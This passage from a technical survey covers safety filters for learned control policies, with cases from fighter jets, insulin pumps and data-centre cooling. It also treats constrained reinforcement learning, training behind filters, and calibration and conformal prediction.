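The system completed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were independent and representative of service, the failure rate would be below about 0.18 percent per pull-up, with 95 percent confidence. The US Air Force began using the system operationally in 2014.

In December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the latest count of rescues, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The figure appears in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on Israel's plan to fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same count but refers to June 2019 as a future date, so the number may be several years old. Neither source gives the number of needless activations or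 of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, saving 12 aircraft that would probably have hit the ground is strong evidence that a late trigger and a simple backup can work on a fast machine.

It is much weaker evidence about learned policies, partly because pilots rarely need the system. Suppose a filter fails once in every 1,000 activations. If a pilot needs it once in 100,000 flight hours, it will fail to prevent a crash once in 100 million hours. If a learned policy flies into danger once an hour, the same filter will fail once every 1,000 hours. A policy that earns more reward near the boundary may also return there repeatedly and find any state where the filter's model is wrong.

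"Do No Harm" also depends on the pilot, because a trained person is normally still flying the aircraft when Auto GCAS switches itself off. An uncrewed jet flown by a learned policy would have nobody to take over, so its filter would need a safe response to bad sensor data.

### Learned policies in a real fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In late 2022 it began flying under learned policies in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that four teams supplied different algorithms for the first flights, with a safety pilot on board who could take control.

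The aircraft already had a protection system from the 1990s, which its operators call safety trips, that monitors more than 200 limits. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that the team did not change these trips when it installed the learned policies. Gray rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

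The policies had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, which at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the policy off.

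That is a good result for the policy, automatic trips and safety pilot combined, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, so the aircraft may have disconnected the policy several times even if the safety pilot never touched the switch. The sample is also small. Kohler reports 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began.

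A safety trip ends the test, which is acceptable for research but would be a poor way to run a mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, uses a backup barrier function $h$, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

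$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how late the filter intervenes. The backup has a weight of about 5 percent when $\beta h = 3$ and 61 percent when $\beta h = 0.5$, and it has full control at the boundary.

A pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, as required, and outside a forbidden area. But the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped only the command and used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 scenarios as successes. An extra margin would probably have prevented the overshoots.

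The filter also started acting well before the aircraft reached the floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bobbed gently as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more weight would reduce this motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. That preference would matter less if a learned policy were flying the jet.

Guardrails can accept commands from a learned policy, but in these flights it filtered only a person's commands. The closest published test with a neural network was a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). A barrier filter kept a controller trained by reinforcement learning within its limits on a detailed model of the X-62A, after the researchers tuned the filter's parameters.

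Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that a learned policy, steering by data from an onboard sensor, intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that, in a parallel campaign, the Air Force evaluated new constraints to keep autonomous software within limits set by the operator, but it gives no results for them.

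### Insulin pumps that stop in time

An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose through the day, and its user adds larger doses at meals. The simplest filter can only stop the background dose. Basal-IQ, made by the US company Tandem, takes a reading from a glucose sensor under the skin every five minutes and extends the recent trend 30 minutes ahead. It suspends the background dose if it predicts a level below 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or if the level is already below 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. It restarts the dose once glucose begins to rise.

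For example, a reading of 110 mg/dL that is falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute extrapolates to 65 in 30 minutes, so the pump stops. Stopping the pump is a weaker fallback than braking a car. If the patient has just taken far too much insulin for a meal, stopping the background dose will not prevent low blood sugar, and the patient has to eat sugar. The filter therefore reduces risk but does not guarantee that the patient stays in a safe set.

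Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the filter's effect in the PROLOG trial, in which 103 people with type 1 diabetes used the pump for three weeks with the filter and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6 percent with the filter and 3.2 percent without. Time above 180 mg/dL, the upper end of the target range, was similar in both periods. The filter modestly improved safety with almost no loss of performance. Because the two periods differed only in the filter, the trial gives clearer evidence of the filter's effect than anything from the X-62A.

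Newer systems also raise the dose. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and increases the background dose if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. It can add a correction dose at most once an hour. The suspension rule is one part of a controller that relies on the prediction throughout.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to this system and 56 to a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. Time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with the automatic system and stayed at 59 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.88 percentage points lower with the automatic system, or about 13 minutes a day.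 Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person on the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous consequence of too little insulin. This happened after a fault in the tubing that carries insulin into the body, which no limit on the calculated dose could have prevented.

Control-IQ is a conventional controller that uses formulas its designers wrote. The iLet, a pump that US regulators cleared in 2023, starts from the user's body weight and keeps adapting its doses to the glucose levels it records. In a 13-week randomised trial by Russell, Beck and colleagues (2022), it raised time in range by 11 percentage points compared with standard care, without a significant change in time below 54 mg/dL. The iLet still only adapts the settings of a control rule that engineers designed, so it is much less likely to behave unexpectedly than a neural network that chooses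 the dose.

*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), by Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues, tested a neural network that chose the insulin dose. The team trained it to imitate an existing predictive controller, and 15 adults used both versions for 20 hours each under supervision in a hotel. Their glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original controller. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0 percent of the time with the network and 1.8 percent with the original. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which matters in a small battery-powered device. The trial shows that a network can closely copy a good controller, but 300 patient-hours are far too few to reveal rare overdoses.

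In patient care, reinforcement learning has mainly been used to make recommendations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a learned dosing policy on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, with doctors supervising its recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL. The trial had no comparison group, so hospital care itself may explain part of the fall.

### Cooling Google's data centres

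Data-centre cooling is the clearest case of a learned system that has been used routinely behind a safety filter. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. In 2016 DeepMind and Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. At the time, the software recommended settings and human operators decided whether to apply them.

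Two years later the software took direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards settings it is uncertain about and checks the rest against limits the operators have defined. It sends the best remaining choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own limits before applying it.

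The second check runs on separate equipment, so a fault in the cloud software cannot disable it. The fallback is the ordinary rule-based controller that ran the plant before. The system switches to it automatically if a problem arises, and operators can switch to it at any time. This fallback is less drastic than a 5-g pull-up, because the controller has already kept the building cool for years and there are usually minutes to correct a poor setting in a large cooling plant.

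The average saving over the earlier controls grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months, as the networks gained more data. The operators deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, and DeepMind acknowledged that this reduced the savings. The company reported these figures itself and published no count of rejected settings or fallbacks, so outsiders can't tell how often the filter corrected the policy.

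Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, later ran a learned policy at two commercial sites and measured savings of about 9 and 13 percent against the existing controllers, less than Google's 30 percent. The algorithm may not be the reason for the difference, since savings also depend on how well the old controller ran and how much freedom the limits leave.

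## Can a system learn within limits without losing performance?

Most safety filters in use today correct a controller that engineers designed without them. Engineers can also build the limits into training, so that the policy learns to do its task within them. Some methods cap the amount of unsafe behaviour expected from the policy, while others train the policy with a safety filter in place. Both can reduce performance, because the limits may rule out the most rewarding behaviour and may make it harder for the algorithm to find the best of what remains.

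### A budget on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the algorithm has to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big]\le b,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost, $b$ the budget, and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

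If the model is known and has few states, a computer can solve the problem exactly. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a delivery car can drive briskly or cautiously. On a brisk trip it earns a reward of 10 but spends 4 seconds too close to other vehicles. On a cautious trip it earns 5 and never gets too close. The limit is an average of 1 second per trip, so the car can't drive briskly every time. If it picks one trip in four at random to drive briskly, it averages exactly 1 second too close and earns an average of 6.25, the most that the limit allows.

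### Putting a price on cost

Real problems usually have too many states for a linear programme. The Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes as the most common approach to constrained reinforcement learning, turns the constraint into a price $\lambda$ on cost. For a fixed price, the algorithm maximises $r - \lambda c$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It then measures the cost of the resulting policy and adjusts the price:

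$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\}.$$

The price rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

For the delivery car, a brisk trip is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and a cautious one is always worth 5. Let $\eta$ be 0.1 and let $\lambda$ start at zero. In the first round the algorithm chooses brisk driving, which exceeds the budget by 3 seconds, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.3. It keeps rising, through 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2, where a brisk trip is still worth 5.2. At 1.5 a brisk trip is worth only 4, and the algorithm switches to cautious driving. Cautious driving is 1 second under the budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 a round until it is back at 1.2 and the algorithm chooses brisk driving again.

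From then on, the price follows a repeating cycle of three cautious rounds and one brisk one. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 1 second, but no single round produces the right policy. Each round uses either four times the budget or none of it, and the first five rounds all exceed the budget. The price moves around 1.25, the value at which cautious and brisk driving are equally good. This value is also the amount of reward that one more second of budget would add.

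Practical algorithms change a neural network gradually instead of switching between two policies, but they oscillate too. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control theory to explain the problem. The usual method sets the penalty for exceeding a limit by adding up past excesses, so the penalty reacts late and then overshoots. The paper's method adds one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the limited quantity is changing, so the penalty can rise before the policy exceeds the limit. This improved results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

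Instability remains a problem. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depended heavily on the step size used to update the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised problem, even with a single penalty weight. It addresses a harder case, in which a neural network sets a separate weight for each state and may wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tests it only in simulation.

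### Smaller steps and cautious trials

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. It limits how far the policy can move in each update. The algorithm uses recent data to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. For the delivery car, it would raise the share of brisk trips a little at a time and stop near 25 percent.

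In theory, the policy then nearly meets the budget after every update. But the estimates use approximations, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that these approximations sometimes lead to bad updates.

Safe exploration with confidence bounds is more cautious, because the algorithm tries only options that its model already predicts are safe. The model is usually a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every untried option. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. For one controller setting the model predicts a clearance of 2 metres, give or take 0.5, and for another 2.5 metres, give or take 2. The algorithm may test the first setting, because its worst plausible clearance is 1.5 metres, but not the second, which could bring the drone within 0.5 metres of the wall. The test result narrows the margin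 of error for similar settings, so the second may become acceptable later.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks of such methods. They generally need a rough model of the system, an initial safe set and a backup controller. Gaussian processes scale poorly to large problems, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

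### What an average can hide

As the insulin example showed, a policy can stay within a cost budget and still cause rare disasters. If a policy crashes in one episode per thousand, at a cost of 100 per crash, its average cost is only 0.1 per episode, but it will crash ten times on average in 10,000 episodes.

A smaller budget would rule this policy out, but the algorithm might have trouble detecting the violation. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the algorithm measures the cost over batches of 100 episodes. About 90 percent of the batches will contain no crash, so the measured cost will be zero and the penalty weight will fall, even though the true cost is twice the budget. In most of the other batches, the measured cost will be 1, and the penalty weight will jump by enough that it rises on average.

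A limit of exactly zero would close the loophole, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the policy (almost) never incurs it. The Lagrangian method works poorly here because the measured cost can't fall below the limit. The multiplier that penalizes the cost can therefore only rise, and a few early crashes may leave it permanently far too high.

These constrained methods may also have to break the limits, for instance by crashing, to learn a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training on a physical machine (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*).

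### Learning behind a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues (IASEAI conference proceedings, July 2026) prove that training behind a safety filter need not lower a system's final performance. Many researchers have assumed that it does, and that it also hinders learning. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which overrides every action that could take the system out of the largest safe set, and no others.

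The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in the safe set throughout training, however bad the policy is. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges with the filter in place. Third, the best policy it can learn this way, when run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

Suppose a robot can take three routes. The first earns a reward of 10 but is unsafe. The other two are safe and earn 8 and 6. A perfect filter blocks only the first route, so the robot can learn to earn 8. An overcautious filter also blocks the second, which leaves the robot with 6. Neither filter allows the robot to earn 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the result only with the best safe policy. How much reward is lost by ruling out unsafe policies depends on the task.

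The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let $\phi(x,u)$ be the action that the filter outputs when the policy proposes $u$ in state $x$. The highest expected reward obtainable behind the filter satisfies

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\Big\{r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x,\phi(x,u)\big]\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe action, and it outputs every safe action when the policy proposes it. Trying all proposals $u$ therefore gives exactly the set of safe actions, and the maximum is the same as if the policy had chosen among the safe actions directly. But that is the equation for the best safe policy. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. By the same reasoning, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum behind the filter also comes within $\varepsilon$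 of the best safe policy.

The second part is simpler because a filter that never changes can be treated as part of the algorithm's environment. Any convergence proof for a fixed environment therefore still applies.

Oh and colleagues make these assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- The largest safe set is closed and contains at least one state, and every training episode starts inside it.
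- The rules by which the system moves and earns reward stay the same, and rewards are bounded.
- The state and action spaces, the transition probabilities, the reward and the filter meet some technical conditions (Borel spaces and measurable functions) that make the expected values well defined.

The convergence result also requires that the algorithm's own conditions, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, still hold behind the filter.

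The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Exact reachability calculations work only for systems with a few variables, and Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that designers who use barrier functions don't know the largest safe set in advance. A valid filter for a smaller set still keeps training safe, but the policy may end up on the route worth 6. A perfect filter must also account for every next state that has any chance of occurring, so if gusts of wind could have any strength, there might be no safe action and no safe set. The third assumption fails when brakes wear out, unless their condition is part of the state.

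This proof relies largely on how the filter is defined, and Hsu and colleagues had already shown that a least restrictive filter still allows the best safe performance. Still, the theorem helps diagnose why a policy trained with a filter falls short of the best safe policy. If the other assumptions hold, either the filter is too cautious or the algorithm has not found the optimum.

### Two tasks in Safety Gymnasium

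Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues built as the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle, again without crossing a wall.

The car's sensors produce 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact reachability calculation. The team therefore trained a neural network to estimate the safety value of each state, along with a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, gives the fallback policy up to 100 simulated steps to bring the car to a stop.

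The two baselines were CPO and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no explicit constraint. For soft actor-critic, an episode ended at the first violation, so the car lost any reward it could still have earned. Each method had five runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return within the step limit |
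|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | Matched soft actor-critic on Goal, highest on Circle |
| Value-based filter | Some, fewer than either baseline | Some, fewer than either baseline | About the same as soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Second most | Most | See above |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower on Goal, very little on Circle |

When the team let CPO run until it converged, its return caught up with those of the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it matched soft actor-critic and the value-based filter but stayed below the rollout-based filter. The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on Circle, probably because driving fast near a wall causes many crashes, which the filter kept the algorithm from exploring. It made less difference on Goal, where the shortest path is often safe anyway.

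These results fit the theorem, and the zero in the first row is impressive for policies that start out knowing nothing. However, the violation counts leave out the filter's training. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the limit for Goal, in a simulator where it could learn what failure was without doing damage. The filter can serve many tasks afterwards, so this training doesn't have to be repeated for each one, but someone has to build the simulator first.

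The comparison with CPO is also uneven. Its policy network had 64 neurons in each hidden layer, against 256 for the others, and it generally needs more data because it learns only from data collected with its latest policy. An unfiltered policy can choose every action that a filtered one can, so the best unfiltered policy must do at least as well as any filtered one. The higher return with a filter on Circle therefore means that soft actor-critic had not found the best policy by the end of training.

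### Why a filter can slow learning down

The theorem describes where learning ends up if it converges, but a filter can make convergence harder. Suppose a barrier filter requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², coasting, or accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter changes each to braking at 2.5 m/s². The car moves the same way and earns the same reward in all three cases, so the algorithm gets no signal that the first proposal was nearly right and the last was badly wrong.

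A safety filter can map several unsafe actions to the same safe one, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each action, and then change the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all the unsafe actions that share a safe replacement, so the policy has no direction to move in and can get stuck. An inaccurate critic may do better, because its errors can make the estimates differ and get the policy moving again.

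The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

$$w\,\|u-\phi(x,u)\|^2,$$

where $w$ sets its weight. With $w = 1$, the three proposals above would lose 0.25, 6.25 and 20.25 points, which tells the algorithm which way to go. In principle the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can always propose the corrected action itself and pay nothing. In practice, a policy that explores at random near the boundary keeps paying, so it may learn to stay too far away.

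Markgraf and colleagues found both effects in simulation. The penalty clearly helped one of their algorithms balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, but it slightly lowered the same algorithm's return in a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles. They also tried building the filter into the policy, so that the algorithm could calculate how each correction depends on the proposal. With a similar penalty added, this sometimes gave better results, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

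### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A policy can also learn to rely on the filter for safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. The permitted space was 5 percent smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking a limit. They trained some policies without a filter and others with a predictive safety filter and a penalty on corrections, then tested every policy with and without the filter.

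| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, small penalty on violations | 208 | 229 | 78.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

The third policy performed best with the filter but was almost useless without it. A stronger penalty fixed this on average, but results without the filter still varied widely and the drone still broke the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place. The theorem also supports this, since it covers only a policy that runs with the same filter it trained with.

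The table also gives a rough idea of how much staying within the limits reduced returns in this task. The highest return without the filter was 229, from a policy that broke the limits, and the highest with it was 214, about 7 percent less. Training with the filter instead of adding it afterwards raised the return from 200 (first row) to 214, though returns varied by around 15 points between runs and starting positions.

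Learning with the filter took fewer steps but more computation per step. The drone needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long, so training would have taken roughly twice as much computing time. With a more detailed simulator that already took 14 milliseconds per step, the filter added only about 2 milliseconds. The saving in steps matters much more on a physical machine, where each trial takes time and a crash causes damage. CPO never converged on these tasks.

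The team then flew a real quadrotor, always with the filter on. The policies trained with the filter scored up to 316 out of a maximum of 375, compared with 264 for one trained without a filter or penalty. A policy trained with only a penalty on violations scored 312, so most of the gain did not require filtering during training. But that policy broke the limits in 14 percent of its training steps, compared with 6 percent for the best policy trained with the filter. The filter did not prevent every violation because the team had allowed it to relax the limits when it could find no other solution.

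### Removing the filter after training

Some robots cannot easily run a filter. A walking robot, for example, has limited computing power and only a noisy estimate of its own position, and a filter that uses the wrong position may make wrong corrections. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use the filter only to train the robot's policy, in a method called *CBF-RL* that is based on control barrier functions.

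During training, a barrier filter corrects each proposed action $u$ to a safe action $u_{\text{safe}}$. The policy also receives an extra reward, which is never positive:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\Big(\frac{dh}{dt}+\alpha h,\ 0\Big)+\exp\Big(-\frac{\|u-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1.$$

The first term is negative when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition by shrinking the margin $h$ too quickly. The rest is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The policy therefore learns from the safe action's outcome but is still penalized for proposing a different action.

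Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter at run time | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The second row confirms that policies come to depend on the filter, since this one did worse without it than a policy trained without any protection. Adding the barrier reward largely solves the problem. But the reward alone works nearly as well as the two together, and with 1,000 layouts the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. Training with the filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. Without a filter at run time, the full method then succeeded 91.7 percent of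 the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the barrier reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would matter more outside a simulator.

They then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands directed it towards them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that made a policy trained without the barrier terms stumble. The demonstrations are good, but the paper gives no failure rate for the physical robot.

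This partly solves the problem of dependence. In the simulated layouts, the fully trained policy failed 73 times in 1,000 without a run-time filter and 10 times with one. Removing the filter led to about seven times as many failures and eliminated any guarantee. This may be acceptable for a robot whose position estimates are too poor for a filter to use. If a machine can run a reliable filter, this kind of training is better used with the filter than instead of it.

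### What the test worlds leave out

Most of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds. In Safety Gymnasium, a robot can fail by touching a pillar, entering a marked hazard, knocking over a vase or bumping into a moving object. These failures are frequent and immediate, so an algorithm soon has many examples to learn from. By contrast, an insulin overdose takes hours to show its effect, and a dangerous traffic situation may come up once in a million kilometres.

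The worlds are also predictable. In the Goal task that Oh and colleagues used, the pillars, the wall and the goal never moved, and the physics was the same in training and testing. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) designed *safe-control-gym* to be harder, with disturbances to the control inputs, the sensor readings and the robot's mass properties. It still doesn't include pedestrians who react to the robot or patients who respond differently to a drug.

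Even taken at face value, the zero violations cover a short time. The rollout-based filter ran for 1.25 million steps across both tasks and all five seeds. If the steps were independent, that record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.4 violations per million steps. A car that made ten decisions a second would take a million steps in about 28 hours. The mathematical guarantee is much stronger than this statistic, but Safety Gymnasium supplies no equations of motion, so the filter presumably made its predictions with the simulator itself. If so, its model of the car was almost perfect, and no filter on a real car could match that.

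## How can a model tell when not to trust its own output?

Outside a simulator, a safety filter's model of the world and the learned components that feed it are always somewhat wrong. These errors are easier to handle if a component signals when one is likely, because the system can then act more cautiously.

A model's output can be unreliable because the case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a chest scan shows a shadow that meant pneumonia in 60 percent of similar training cases and heart failure in the other 40. The scan is familiar but doesn't settle the diagnosis. If a patient instead has a disease that was missing from the training data, the model still divides 100 percent among the diseases it was trained on, so its probabilities mean little, even though one of them may be very high. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues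 (2025) argue that much research on detecting unfamiliar inputs confuses these two situations.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose a dosing program predicts a 20 percent risk of low blood sugar on each of 500 nights. If the program is calibrated, low blood sugar will occur on about 100 of those nights. If it occurs on 200, the program understates the risk.

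A calibrated prediction can still be uninformative. If low blood sugar occurs on 5 percent of nights, a program that predicts 5 percent every night is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing a dose.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

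$T$ is normally 1, but an engineer can choose the value that best fits a set of held-out cases. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first label gets a probability of 87 percent at $T = 1$ and 67 percent at $T = 2$. The ranking of the labels stays the same.

The temperature is the only number to fit, so a small set of held-out cases is enough. The National Academies committee notes that a system can even adjust its calibration during operation if the correct answer is available quickly, as when a car's sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went. But the held-out cases must resemble those the system handles in use, so a temperature that suits one hospital may be wrong for another.

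### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one, by returning a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen average rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training. Give each a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label.
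2. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new case, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the method returns the set of labels with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model gives a patient 70 percent for pneumonia, 20 percent for heart failure and 10 percent for neither, the set contains both diseases. If it gives pneumonia 95 percent, the set contains only pneumonia.

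The method also works for numerical predictions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version that uses the size of the prediction error as the score. If the 90th smallest error among blood-sugar forecasts is 25 mg/dL, a forecast of 100 becomes an interval from 75 to 125.

The proof starts by ranking the new case's score together with the 99 others. If the new case arose in the same way as the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (assuming no ties). It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest 90, so the set contains the true label with probability 90/100. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general result, a probability of $k/(n+1)$, which is never less than $1-\alpha$. This guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, although a poor model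 produces larger sets.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the cases does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy planning, states that the guarantee relies on exchangeability between the held-out cases and the future one. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break exchangeability. Successive positions of a car also violate it, because each depends on the last.

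A strict guarantee needs a lot of data. With only eight held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 9, and there is no ninth score. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) specifies an infinite threshold in this case, so the method returns every label. For the threshold to be finite, $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. For a miss rate of one in a billion, an engineer would need 999,999,999 held-out cases, so conformal prediction alone can't bring a learned component to the failure rates that aviation requires.

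The 90 percent is also an average over the sets of held-out cases the engineer might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true coverage of any particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 87 or 93 percent. The standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

### How an average can hide a badly served group

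Suppose the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92 percent of patients in a group that makes up 95 percent of the population, but for only 52 percent of the remaining patients. The average is

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 90\%.$$

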